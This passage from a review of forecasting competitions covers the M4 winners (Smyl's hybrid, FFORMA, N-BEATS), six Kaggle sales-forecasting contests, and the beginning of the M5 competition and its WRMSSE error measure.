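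Smyl trained each model from six to nine random starting points and averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes of each run, so every final forecast is an average of at least two dozen. For monthly and quarterly data, he also split the series at random into two halves in each run and trained a separate model on each. For the other frequencies, he trained several models together, each specialising in some of the series. After each pass, the program assigned every series to the models that had forecast it best, for example four out of five, and each model then trained only on its assigned series.

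Smyl chose the network designs by holding back the last values of the published histories and testing the designs on them. He suspected that he had overfitted some of the designs to these tests, and believed a more standard network would have done almost as well on monthly data.

No published experiment has removed the hybrid's parts one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In 2017 Smyl built networks for the M3 series, using a separate program to remove the seasonal pattern. The networks beat the classical statistical methods on yearly data but not on monthly data, and were less accurate than his statistical models in every category. This suggests that building the seasonal adjustment into the hybrid's training helped a good deal. The M4 results fit this explanation, since the hybrid clearly beat Theta with Box-Cox on monthly data but had no lead on yearly data, which have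 no seasonal pattern.

The hybrid did poorly on daily and weekly series at least partly because Smyl had concentrated on the three frequencies that made up 95% of the data. Afterwards he noticed that the smoothing weights were still changing when training ended. Letting them change three times as fast brought the hybrid level with the best reference methods on these series.

### FFORMA

The runner-up, *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), uses machine learning to weight and combine the forecasts of existing methods. *Fast ES-RNN* (2019) lists these methods as automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, TBATS, a naive and a seasonal naive forecast, a random walk and a small neural network.

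The procedure has two phases. In the first, the program hides the last values of a large collection of series, forecasts them with all the methods and records each method's error. It also describes every series by a list of features, such as its length and the strength of its trend and season. Gradient-boosted trees take these features as inputs and produce a score $p_m$ for each method $m$. The program converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

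$$w_m = \frac{e^{p_m}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}} .$$

Training adjusts the trees to reduce the average error that these weights give over the whole collection. In the second phase, the program computes the features of a new series, gets the weights from the trees and takes the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.

FFORMA weights forecasting methods by how well they did on thousands of similar series. An ordinary model-selection program would instead pick the method that best predicted values held back from the series itself, a choice that depends heavily on luck when the series is short. If Theta usually did well on short yearly series with a steady trend, FFORMA gives Theta a high weight for a new series of this kind, even if the few values in that series provide little evidence about which method suits it.

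FFORMA is therefore a global method, though in a different sense from Smyl's hybrid. It learns across series which methods work, but nearly all the forecasts come from local statistical models.

Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, also combined Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA with unequal weights, but based the weights on how well each method had forecast earlier parts of the same series. They came fifth, 0.005 behind FFORMA in OWA, so learning the weights from many series brought at most a small gain over learning them from each series alone.

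### A median of four statistical models

In *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020) describe their entry, which combined forecasts without learned weights. They ran four automatic programs on each series and took the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. The programs were ETS, ARIMA, a version of Theta that adjusts itself to each series, and complex exponential smoothing, which can move gradually between a level and a trend.

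This combination came sixth overall, second on weekly data and third on quarterly data. The table shows how much higher the error would have been with each program alone.

| Program alone | sMAPE, yearly | sMAPE, monthly | sMAPE, all series | MASE, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Theta | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ARIMA | 11.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| ETS | 12.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
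| Complex exponential smoothing | 10.8% | 6.7% | 8.5% | 9.6% |

The median of the four models' forecasts beat each individual model on both measures. Petropoulos and Svetunkov attribute this to the variety of the models, which tend to fail on different series. If ARIMA forecasts a fall and the other three forecast a rise, the median will still be a rise.

A plain average would have done almost as well as the median overall, with an sMAPE only 0.3% higher and the same MASE. The median mattered on hourly data, where the sMAPE of complex exponential smoothing was more than twice that of the combination. A plain average would have raised the combination's hourly sMAPE by 16%.

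The combination took about 4.5 seconds per series for ten years of monthly data, compared with 2.8 for ARIMA alone. It forecast each series using only that series' own data, and anyone could have assembled it from free software. It improved on the OWA of Comb, M4's main reference method, by 5.6%, about two thirds of Smyl's 8.6% improvement. Most of the improvement over Comb in M4 was therefore possible without machine learning.

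### What M4 showed

The organisers interpreted the results as evidence for combining forecasts. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. Makridakis concluded that single methods, whether statistical or machine-learning, were "of limited value" and that progress would come from hybrids and combinations. On this view, M4 confirmed the 1982 finding that averaging helps and supported the 2018 retest's finding that pure machine-learning methods performed poorly.

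Makridakis and Petropoulos later wrote that M4 had proved complex methods much more accurate than simple ones, and called this a "forecasting spring" after a winter that had begun with the 1979 study. They also cited Michael Gilliland, who thought it was time to give up both ARIMA and the belief that complex methods are no better than simple ones.

Smyl's result supports the claim about complexity. The case is weaker for the rest of the leading group, because it depends on whether a median of four standard programs counts as complex. Petropoulos and Svetunkov, who used that median, called their approach very simple.

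The M4 results do not support the verdict against ARIMA. ARIMA was a component of the entries that came second, fifth and sixth. On its own, it was slightly more accurate than ETS in Petropoulos and Svetunkov's comparison, and it scored 0.891 on Ebrahim and El-Kotory's 1,000 monthly series, ahead of Comb (0.911) and Theta (0.926). Any case for abandoning ARIMA on this evidence would also apply to automatic exponential smoothing.

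Machine-learning researchers could point out that the two best entries used machine learning. Smyl said machine learning needs cross-learning, or learning from many series at once, to succeed in forecasting. Löning and Király objected that M4 ranked methods that learn from many series alongside methods that use only one, without marking the difference. They considered this unfair to the statistical methods, some of which could also have used the other series.

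The results suggest that sharing information between series helped, and that the size of the gain depended on how an entrant used that information. FFORMA used other series to set the weights of a combination and beat Fiorucci and Louzada's entry by 0.005. Smyl, who used them to train a network that forecasts the trend, beat the same entry by 0.022. These comparisons are rough because the entries differed in many other ways.

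M4 was weakest as a test of pure machine learning, because it had only six such entries and two basic networks run by the organisers. Some practitioners, including Brundage in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), also saw differences between the contest and their forecasting at work. The poor results of six entries could not show that a network needs built-in exponential smoothing to forecast well. Within a year, *N-BEATS* (2019) reported a pure network that was more accurate than Smyl's hybrid on the same 100,000 series.

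## N-BEATS and other networks tested on the M4 data afterwards

After M4, Makridakis expected progress to come from hybrids and combinations of methods. Boris Oreshkin and three colleagues disputed this in *N-BEATS* (neural basis expansion analysis). They built a network with no exponential smoothing or other statistical model and tested it on the M4 series. Its OWA was 0.795, compared with 0.821 for Smyl's winning hybrid. But the M4 holdout was already public, so the test was not blind.

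### How the network works

N-BEATS takes a window of past values, between two and seven times as long as the horizon, and forecasts the whole horizon at once. It is a chain of blocks. Each block passes its input through four layers of hidden nodes and produces two outputs: a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the input, called the backcast. The network subtracts the backcast from the block's input and passes the remainder to the next block. At the end it adds up the partial forecasts. If block $k$ receives $x_k$ and produces the backcast $\hat{x}_k$ and the partial forecast $\hat{y}_k$, then

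$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \hat{x}_k , \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_k \hat{y}_k .$$

Suppose the input is 104, 106, 124 and 126. The first block might reconstruct it as a straight line, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and forecast 140 and 150. The second block then receives the remainder, 4, −4, 4 and −4, and might continue the zigzag with 4 and −4. Adding the two forecasts gives 144 and 146. Boosted trees also fit the errors left by earlier trees, but N-BEATS trains all its blocks together.

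Each block produces its outputs by adding basic curves together, and its hidden layers calculate how much of each curve to use. In the generic version, which has 30 blocks, training also determines the shapes of the curves. Oreshkin and colleagues did not rescale its inputs or build in any knowledge of trends and seasons.

They also made a restricted version whose forecasts are easier to interpret. Its first three blocks can produce only trend curves and its last three only seasonal waves. If $t$ runs from 0 to just below 1 over a horizon of $H$ steps, the two parts of the forecast are

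$$\theta_0 + \theta_1 t + \theta_2 t^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2-1 \rfloor} \left( a_i \cos 2\pi i t + b_i \sin 2\pi i t \right) .$$

A user can plot the trend and seasonal parts of the forecast separately, much as forecasters do when they decompose a series. However, the seasonal part is only weakly restricted, because over M4's 18-month horizon it combines 17 independent curves, which can produce almost any pattern, seasonal or not.

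### The ensemble and the chain of blocks

Each version's M4 score comes from the median forecast of 180 networks. The networks differ in the error measure they were trained to minimise (sMAPE, MASE or MAPE, which divides each error by the true value alone), in their window length and in their random starting weights. With three measures and six window lengths, there are 18 combinations, so 180 networks means ten random starts for each. Training one network for all of M4 took between half an hour and two hours on a graphics processor, so all 180 would take 90 to 360 hours.

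With only 18 networks, both versions still beat Smyl's entry, the generic one scoring 0.803 and the restricted one 0.800. Oreshkin and colleagues give no holdout score for a single network in their text or tables. Smyl's entry also averaged many forecasts, so the published comparison is between two ensembles.

Using a chain of 30 blocks instead of one lowered the generic design's sMAPE only from 11.15% to 10.94% on the last part of the published histories. A single block has no remainder to pass on, so it is an ordinary feed-forward network with a few layers. Most of the accuracy therefore probably came from training on thousands of series at once and from averaging. Still, the gain from 30 blocks was about as large as the final lead over Smyl, which was 0.24 percentage points.

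A very deep network needs the connections between blocks. When Oreshkin and colleagues removed both the subtraction and the summing of partial forecasts, leaving a plain network of the same depth, the generic version's OWA rose to 1.030, worse than Naive 2.

### Results on M4, M3 and tourism data

The table gives official M4 scores, which differ slightly from those in Löning and Király's rerun. "Both versions" pools the generic and restricted networks.

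| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily, hourly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, both versions | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.795 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.797 |
| N-BEATS, restricted | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| Smyl | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.914 | 0.838 |
| Theta with Box-Cox | 0.788 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.861 |
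| Trotta (best pure entry in 2018) | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.991 | 0.915 |

N-BEATS led Smyl's hybrid by 0.026, more than the hybrid's lead of 0.017 over FFORMA. Of the three main frequencies, the gain was largest on quarterly data. Oreshkin and colleagues also divided the series by frequency and subject into 31 groups, and N-BEATS had a significantly lower sMAPE than Smyl's hybrid in 18 of them. On the nearly 11,000 monthly series from individual firms, the hybrid's sMAPE was 0.34 percentage points lower than that of N-BEATS.

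They ran the same designs on M3 and on 1,311 tourism series from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions.

| Method | M3, sMAPE | Tourism, MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, both versions | 12.37% | 18.52% |
| N-BEATS, generic | 12.47% | 18.47% |
| N-BEATS, restricted | 12.43% | 18.97% |
| Best earlier method listed | 12.71% | 19.35% |
| Theta | 13.01% | 20.88% |
| ForecastPro | 13.19% | 19.84% |
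| ARIMA | 14.01% | 20.96% |

N-BEATS had the lowest average error on both datasets, but not on every subset. On M3's yearly series, a method that Smyl and Karthik Kuber published in 2016 had an error of 15.23%, against 15.93% for N-BEATS. On the quarterly tourism data, the restricted version was slightly less accurate than several Kaggle entries.

### Testing after the holdout is public

A public holdout can influence which design researchers choose to report, as with Hill and colleagues' networks on the 1982 series. Researchers also know which approaches won and what score they have to beat, and they may not publish their results if none of their designs beats it.

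As a usual precaution, Oreshkin and colleagues held back the last part of each published history, as long as the forecast horizon, and used it to choose their settings. They then retrained the networks on the full histories and scored them on the official holdout. Readers have to trust that the holdout scores did not influence any of their choices.

Such influence could have affected the result. Oreshkin and colleagues compared several ways of connecting the blocks on the M4 holdout, using 18 generic networks each time. The published design scored 0.803. A version without the subtraction, in which every block received the original input, scored 0.822, and one that took its forecast from the last block alone scored 0.811. An entrant who had chosen either alternative beforehand would have finished roughly level with Smyl or slightly ahead. There is no sign that the team chose its design by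 comparing holdout scores, but much of its lead depended on a choice that it would have had to make in advance in a blind test.

The results on M3 and tourism only partly remove this worry, because those holdouts were public too, M3's for almost two decades. Still, a design that owed its success to the M4 holdout would probably not have led on the other two datasets as well. The number and width of the layers stayed the same across all three, although the team adjusted how much recent history to sample and how long to train, from 20 to 15,000 batches of examples. The results are good evidence that a network without a statistical component could match the best hybrid, but weaker evidence that it led by exactly 0.026. N-BEATS was later tested on a hidden holdout as part of an entry in the M5 competition.

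Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, used the holdout much more directly. They combined the M4 forecasts from Smyl's hybrid and four statistical methods using FFORMA's weighting procedure. On yearly, quarterly and monthly data the combination scored 0.788, ahead of N-BEATS at 0.799. But these forecasts cover only the holdout period, so the weights had to be learned from true holdout values. Cawood and van Zyl learned them from nine tenths of the series and scored the combination on the remaining tenth, in rotation, so that no series' holdout values affected its own weights. Entrants in 2018, however, had no holdout values to learn from.

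Values from the holdout period may help a model even when they belong to other series. On daily data, one of Cawood and van Zyl's combinations, a neural network, scored 0.927, compared with 0.98 for Comb and 1.05 for Smyl. Daily series may have moved together during the holdout period, and the network could then have learned the common movement from the other series. This would be a form of leakage, which occurs when a model has access in training to test data or data closely tied to it.

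### Simple machine learning on hourly data

Löning and Király trained four standard regression programs on one series at a time. They first removed a linear trend from each series, and tried the programs with and without seasonal adjustment. One of the four was the random forest that nearly matched Smyl on M4's hourly data. The table shows the hourly OWA.

| Method | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
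|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.587 | 0.493 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.611 | 0.496 |
| Linear regression | 0.654 | 0.501 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.630 | 0.544 |

ARIMA scored 0.577 in the same rerun, so the machine-learning methods beat it only after seasonal adjustment, with nearest neighbour just ahead. The programs had a full day of past values as inputs, so they could in principle have learned the daily pattern themselves. Ben Taieb and colleagues had found the same benefit from seasonal adjustment on NN5's cash machine data.

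An hourly OWA near 0.5 is also less impressive than it looks, because Naive 2 is a weak benchmark for these series. A forecast that repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day scored 0.628, slightly better than Trotta's network at 0.634. The random forest improved on this seasonal naive forecast, with an sMAPE of 11.0% against 13.9%, and running it on all of M4 took less than a tenth of ARIMA's computing time. N-BEATS, which learned from all the hourly series together, was more accurate than both, with an hourly sMAPE of 8.2%.

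Löning and Király also built simple hybrids by training regression models on the errors that Theta with Box-Cox made on each series. With a random forest, the OWA improved slightly on hourly data, from 1.009 to 0.985, but worsened over all series from 0.876 to 0.925. Adding machine learning to a good statistical model in this way did not reproduce Smyl's success, perhaps because each regression model learned only from the errors on one series, which may be mostly noise, while Smyl's network learned from many series.

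### Networks trained on M4 in 2026

Researchers still test new networks on M4, but a network reported as the best may be the best only among the methods in that paper's comparison. *LeapTS* (Pan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that decides at each step how far ahead to forecast next. Its OWA of 0.834 was the best of the 16 networks compared. Smyl's hybrid, which the comparison leaves out, had scored a better 0.821 eight years earlier. The two figures appear to be comparable, because dividing the new network's sMAPE of 11.67% and MASE of 1.546 by Naive 2's 13.56% and 1.912, then averaging the ratios as the contest did, gives the published OWA to within rounding.

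Pan and colleagues list N-BEATS at 0.855, well above the 0.795 its inventors reported, possibly because the lower figure comes from a large ensemble and the higher one from a single network. If so, N-BEATS needed an ensemble to beat Smyl's model.

In *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of network with ETS and ARIMA. In their new method, the network produces a curve over the forecast horizon, and a user can read a forecast for any step from that curve. The table gives the method's results with an LSTM on the M4 data. A score of 1 means the same accuracy as the naive forecast.

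| M4 series | LSTM | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.803 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Quarterly | 0.743 | 0.871 | 0.914 |
| Monthly | 0.711 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Weekly | 0.784 | 0.951 | 0.903 |
| Daily | 0.836 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Hourly | 0.172 | 0.416 | 0.199 |

These scores use root mean squared error over a series of cut-off dates near the end of each history, whereas M4 used a single date, so they cannot be compared with the OWAs of Smyl or N-BEATS. The study did, however, test all its methods in the same way. The LSTM's scores are averages over five separate runs, so it beat ETS and ARIMA at every frequency without an ensemble. ETS and ARIMA are easier to beat than the best statistical entries in M4, such as the median of four models.

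The LSTM did not keep this lead on all other data. ETS was more accurate on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series of the 1982 competition, and on monthly tourism data it scored 0.448 against the LSTM's 0.586. These collections are far smaller than M4, which has 48,000 monthly series compared with 366 in the tourism data, so the network had less to learn from. But size can't be the whole explanation, because M3's "other" group has only 174 series and the LSTM beat ETS there, scoring 0.235 against 0.715.

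## Six Kaggle forecasting contests, 2014 to 2018

M4's entrants had only the past values of each series, its frequency and its subject. A retailer usually knows more, such as which products it will promote next week and which days are holidays. Companies had been running contests on Kaggle with this kind of information since 2014. Boosted trees won one in 2015 and neural networks won another in 2017, before M4 began. Academic forecasters mostly overlooked these results until Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six of the contests in *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2021).

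All six contests used daily or weekly series and provided covariates, information about how the series were grouped (by store or product category, for example), or both. Bojer and Meldgaard read the forum posts in which entrants in the top 25 of each contest described their methods. Kaggle did not require entrants to share their methods, and many of the top 25 did not.

The reviewers also ran two simple benchmarks, the naive and the seasonal naive forecast. The last column of the table shows by what percentage the winner's error was lower than that of the better benchmark. These figures come from an earlier version of the review, *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020). Each contest had its own error measure, so the percentages are not comparable between rows.

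| Contest | Series | Horizon | Covariates | Winning method | Error below benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 weekly, by store and department | 1–39 weeks | Holidays, markdowns, temperature, fuel and consumer prices, unemployment | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and simpler models | 27% |
| Walmart stormy weather, 2015 | 255 daily, by product and store | 1–7 days | Weather | Smooth curves and a linear regression | 30% |
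| Rossmann drugstores, 2015 | 1,115 daily, by store | 1–48 days | Promotions, holidays, closures, weather, Google searches | Boosted trees | 74% |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | About 145,000 daily, by page and type of traffic | 12–42 days | None beyond details in the page's address | Recurrent networks | 27% |
| Corporación Favorita groceries, 2018 | About 210,000 daily, by product and store | 1–16 days | Promotions, holidays, oil prices | Boosted trees and networks | 60% |
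| Recruit restaurant visits, 2018 | 821 daily, by restaurant | 1–39 days | Reservations, holidays | Boosted trees and networks | 27% |

These benchmarks are easy to beat. Bojer and Meldgaard left out exponential smoothing and Theta because both need series without missing values. In the Rossmann contest, the seasonal naive forecast had nearly four times the winner's error. A median of each store's sales for the same weekday, year and promotion status had less than one and a half times the winner's error, so a simple forecast that accounts for promotions removes most of the winner's 74% margin.

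Comparing the winners with entries that used statistical models gives a better idea of what machine learning added. In the Rossmann contest, the best such entry came 26th, with an error about 11% above the winner's, though it also used boosted trees to correct its ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts. In the Wikipedia contest, an entry that combined moving medians with Kalman filters (which update a state-space model as each value arrives) came eighth, about 6% behind the winner. In the Recruit contest, a Kalman filter entry came 33rd, only 2.4% behind.

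### Why statistical methods won the Walmart contests

In the first Walmart contest, entrants had 33 months of sales from 45 stores. *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer, 2019) explains that sales followed a strong yearly pattern with peaks around holidays, and that errors in the special holiday weeks counted five times as much as errors in other weeks. Some holidays fall in a different week each year, so a model with a fixed yearly cycle can put the peak in the wrong week. The top eight entrants all shifted the past data to line up the holidays.

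The winner also used the other stores to get a clearer view of each store's seasonal pattern. He put the sales of one department into a table $Y$ with a row for each week and a column for each store, and approximated it by a singular value decomposition:

$$Y \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} .$$

Here $u_k$ is a pattern over the weeks, $v_k$ gives how strongly each store follows it, and $\sigma_k$ is its overall size. Reproducing the table exactly could take 45 patterns, one per store, but he kept only the largest 10 to 15. This preserves a Christmas peak that many stores share but mostly removes a random jump in one store. He then removed the seasonal pattern from each cleaned series, forecast the rest by exponential smoothing and added the seasonal pattern back. His entry averaged this model with several others, but this model would have won on its own.

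The third-placed entrant in Kaggle's Walmart contest lined up the holidays, averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, and adjusted the result for growth and warm days. The entrant's error was 4% higher than the winner's. *Kaggle Walmart Recruiting Challenge Third Place* lists a simpler version without the entrant's judgement calls, which was only a further 1.6% worse.

Machine-learning methods did well only as parts of larger ensembles. Bojer suggests that the covariates contained little information, and that entrants didn't rescale the series so that one model could learn from stores of different sizes. The software was also less developed, and XGBoost, which made boosted trees popular on Kaggle, came out after this contest. Bojer and Meldgaard therefore think it is impossible to know whether statistical methods would still win either Walmart contest today.

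In the second contest, entrants had to fill in sales for the three days on either side of a storm. They could see later sales, so this was not quite forecasting. Having data on both sides of the gap suits methods that draw a smooth curve through a series. The winner fitted such a curve to each series, then used a single linear regression across all the series to explain deviations from the curves by weekday, holiday and weather. The weather data barely helped, even though entrants had the actual weather instead of a forecast. An ensemble that included XGBoost came third.

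### The boosted trees that won the Rossmann contest

Gert Jacobusse, who won the Rossmann contest, used only XGBoost for his final models. He explains in *Winning Model Documentation* (Jacobusse, 2015) that most of the work was preparing the inputs. Boosted trees treat each day at each store as a separate row in a table instead of processing the series in order, so each row has to include any information about the past that the model needs.

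For a Monday with a promotion, a row could include the store's average sales on earlier Mondays with promotions over the last quarter, half-year, year and two years. Other inputs counted the days before, since or within an event, such as a promotion, the summer holidays or a store refurbishment. Trees can't extrapolate a rising trend, so Jacobusse also fitted a simple local model to each store's recent sales, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and used its projection as an input to the winning global tree model.

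Jacobusse created more inputs than the trees could handle without overfitting. He held back the last six weeks of data, trained over 500 models on random selections of inputs and measured the error of every pair of models on those six weeks. He then trained one large model on the combined inputs of the best models and averaged its forecasts with those of two models he had designed by hand. He also added versions trained only on data from May to September. The average had about 5% less error than the best single model. Because he compared more than 100,000 pairs on one six-week period, the best pairs could easily have scored well by chance, and Jacobusse was surprised that this did not seem to happen.

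Models that ignored the most recent month were almost as accurate as those that used it, and Jacobusse concluded that the stores' sales were fairly stable. This helps to explain why exponential smoothing had little to offer here. Its main strength is following recent changes in level, but these sales depended more on promotions and the calendar. The third-placed team trained a neural network that took no past sales as inputs and forecast from the store, the date, promotions, holidays and other covariates.

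One entrant's scores allow a rough comparison of local and global models. In *Kaggle forecasting*, mabrek reports an error of 11.97% for a separate linear regression per store, which placed 516th, and 11.84% for a single XGBoost model of all stores, which would have placed 379th. The average of the two had an error of 11.26% and would have placed 66th. Combining the two different kinds of model reduced the error over four times as much as switching from the local regressions to the global XGBoost model.

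### The recurrent network that won the Wikipedia contest

Artur Suilin won the Wikipedia contest with a recurrent network that he describes in *How it works*. He saw recurrent networks as a more flexible extension of ARIMA that saved him from choosing ARIMA settings for 145,000 series.

The network has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the page's history day by day and summarises it in a memory. The decoder starts from this memory and forecasts one day at a time, using each forecast as an input for the next. Both parts use gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM but simpler. Suilin added 1 to the page views to avoid zeros, took the logarithm, and rescaled each series to have the same mean and spread. He also gave the network the day of the week, the page's country and site, the type of visitor, the page's median views, and measures of how strongly its views repeated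 each quarter and each year.

Recurrent networks tend to lose information from more than a few hundred steps back, which makes a yearly pattern hard to learn from daily data. Suilin first gave the decoder the encoder's outputs from 364, 365 and 366 days earlier, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. This reduced the error considerably. He then built a version in which a second small network selected which past days to use. In the end he replaced both versions with a simpler method, adding the page views from a year, half a year and a quarter earlier to the inputs for each day. The results were slightly better, and the encoder now needed only 60 to 90 days of history instead of 300 to 400. All three lags were longer than the longest forecast horizon, so the earlier page views were known for every day he had to forecast.

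The contest used sMAPE, which stays at 200% on days without page views however close to zero the forecast gets, so a network can't learn from those days. Suilin therefore trained his on a smoothed version,

$$\frac{2\,|f_t - y_t|}{\max\left(|y_t| + |f_t| + 0.1,\; 0.6\right)} .$$

When the true value is zero, a forecast of 1 now has an error of 182% and a forecast of 0.1 has an error of 33%, so training can improve the forecast gradually.

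The data were so noisy that accuracy varied from one training step to the next and from one set of random starting weights to another. Suilin trained three networks from different starting weights and saved each one at ten points late in its training. The final forecast averaged the forecasts of these 30 saved networks, each of which used a moving average of its recent weights instead of the latest ones.

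He tested his designs on later dates than those used for training. He also tried testing on held-out pages, but the error on these pages followed the training error and was almost unrelated to accuracy on future dates. An automatic search found many different network settings with about the same accuracy. Other entrants did well with convolutional and ordinary feed-forward networks, and neural networks took six of the top eight places. The choice of design evidently mattered less than training one model on a very large number of series.

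### Favorita and Recruit

Entrants in the two contests of 2018 borrowed heavily from earlier winners. The Favorita winner averaged two kinds of LightGBM model with two kinds of network, one of which had come sixth in the Wikipedia contest. Lingzhi's *5th Place Solution of Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting* describes a network similar in structure to Suilin's. The winner trained a separate model for each of the 16 days ahead, because the most useful inputs can change with the horizon. He used only one, three or five months of the available 55, because older data did not improve his test results. His error was 60% below the benchmark's, and the 50th-placed entry's was 59% below.

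In the Recruit contest, the four winners averaged forecasts from boosted trees and feed-forward networks, with restaurant reservations as an important input. Recurrent and convolutional networks did about 2% worse, possibly because the data covered so few restaurants. Some entrants improved their forecasts for Golden Week, a Japanese holiday period that appeared only once in the training data, by treating each holiday as a Saturday.

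### How the data differed from M3 and M4

Bojer and Meldgaard described every series in the six contests, M3 and M4 by five numbers: the strength of its trend, the strength of its season, how closely each value resembles the one before, how its fluctuations change with its level, and its spectral entropy. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variation in a series is spread over cycles of different lengths. If cycle $k$ out of $K$ accounts for a share $s_k$ of the variation, one can calculate it as

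$$-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \log s_k .$$

Entropy is close to 1 for pure noise and close to 0 for a series that follows a single regular cycle. A series with high entropy is therefore hard to forecast from its own past.

The Kaggle series had higher entropy than most series in M3 and M4, with weaker trends and less resemblance between neighbouring values. They also contained many more zeros. More than 98% of the series in the Stormy Weather, Rossmann, Favorita and Recruit contests had at least one zero, as did about 26% of the Wikipedia series and about 16% of the Walmart store sales series. M4 had excluded series with gaps in sales. It contained only a few series similar to Kaggle's, because little of its data was daily or weekly.

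The reviewers inferred from this that machine learning does best on detailed data with many zeros and useful outside information. Covariates known in advance, such as promotions, holidays and reservations, usually helped, while weather and economic indicators added little.

The six contests support the point about covariates better than the point about zeros. Bojer and Meldgaard filled missing days with zeros, so many of the zeros in the Rossmann and Recruit data probably mark days when the stores and restaurants were closed. Regular closing days are much easier to predict than sales that happen once a fortnight. The Wikipedia contest fits both points poorly, because neural networks dominated it with no useful covariates and relatively few zeros. Statistical methods won the two earliest contests, so better software could explain part of the later change in winners.

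The reviewers also suspected that boosted trees are especially good at using outside information. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) provide some support for this in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*. They compared LightGBM with a network that carries each product's state forward under the planned prices and promotions. LightGBM was clearly more accurate on heavily promoted products in six of nine datasets.

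### Forecasts for M5

Bojer and Meldgaard used the six contests to make nine forecasts about M5, a contest on Walmart sales that Kaggle hosted from March to June 2020. Their accepted manuscript is dated two weeks before the contest closed. The table compares eight of the forecasts with the results reported in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) and two later papers. The ninth, which the table leaves out, was about how entrants would train their models to produce prediction intervals.

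| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The series would resemble Favorita's | Largely true, but M5 had more series with long gaps between sales |
| The winner would learn across series, and global or hybrid models would beat local ones | True: practically all of the top 50 learned across series |
| Information on stores and categories would widen the gap between local and global models | Plausible: the winner's lead over the best benchmark grew from under 10% in M4 to 22%, but much else had changed |
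| Boosted trees and networks would both beat the statistical benchmarks | True: four of the top five used LightGBM, and the other used LSTM networks |
| Ensembles would take the top places, probably mixing trees and networks | Partly true: the winner averaged only trees, and the third-placed team only networks |
| Top entrants would test their models on held-back data | True |
| Prices, promotions and holidays would improve accuracy | True overall |
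| Entrants would invent new ways to use the grouping of products and stores | Mostly false: the leaders forecast each product in each store, and two then rescaled the results |

In *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021), Theodorou, Wang and colleagues compared 42 features of the M5 and Favorita series and found only small differences. But they classed 73% of the M5 series as intermittent, meaning that sales of fairly steady size were separated by long gaps, compared with 25% of the Favorita series. Tree-based methods also led M5's separate ranking for prediction intervals, according to *Forecasting with trees* (2021).

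Most of these forecasts were fairly safe, because M5 had data similar to Favorita's and drew entrants from the same community. The forecast about mixed ensembles was riskier, and later evidence supports it more than M5 did. When Iyer and Dabbeeru averaged LightGBM with their network, the average had the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons on retail data, including the M5 and Favorita series.

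## The M5 competition of 2020

For M5, the organisers of M4 moved the contest to Kaggle and used sales data from a single company, Walmart, along with prices and a calendar of events. M5 attracted 5,507 teams from 101 countries, compared with 49 valid entries in M4.

### The data

Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 food, household and hobby products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Each product in each store had its own series, making 30,490 in total. The history covered 1,941 days, from January 2011 to May 2016, and entrants had to forecast the next 28 days. Most of the products sell slowly. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) reports that about 68% of the daily sales figures are zero.

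Entrants also received each product's weekly price in each store and a list of holidays, religious festivals and sporting events. Another variable marked the days when each state allowed people to buy food with SNAP benefits, federal food aid for low-income households.

Retailers need forecasts for whole stores and departments as well as for single products. The organisers therefore added up the series by store, state, department, category and combinations of these, which gave 42,840 series at 12 levels. Teams submitted only the 30,490 forecasts for the lowest level, which could be summed to produce the others (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*).

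Until the end of May 2020, a public leaderboard scored submissions on the 28 days before the final test period. The organisers then released the sales for those days, and teams had until the end of June to submit final forecasts without feedback. M5 was therefore a blind test, unlike the later tests of N-BEATS and other networks on the M4 data.

### WRMSSE

M5 used a new error measure, the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE). It starts from an unweighted error for each series. For a horizon of $h$ days after a history of $n$ days,

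$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} (y_t - f_t)^2}{\dfrac{1}{n-1}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{n} (y_t - y_{t-1})^2}} .$$

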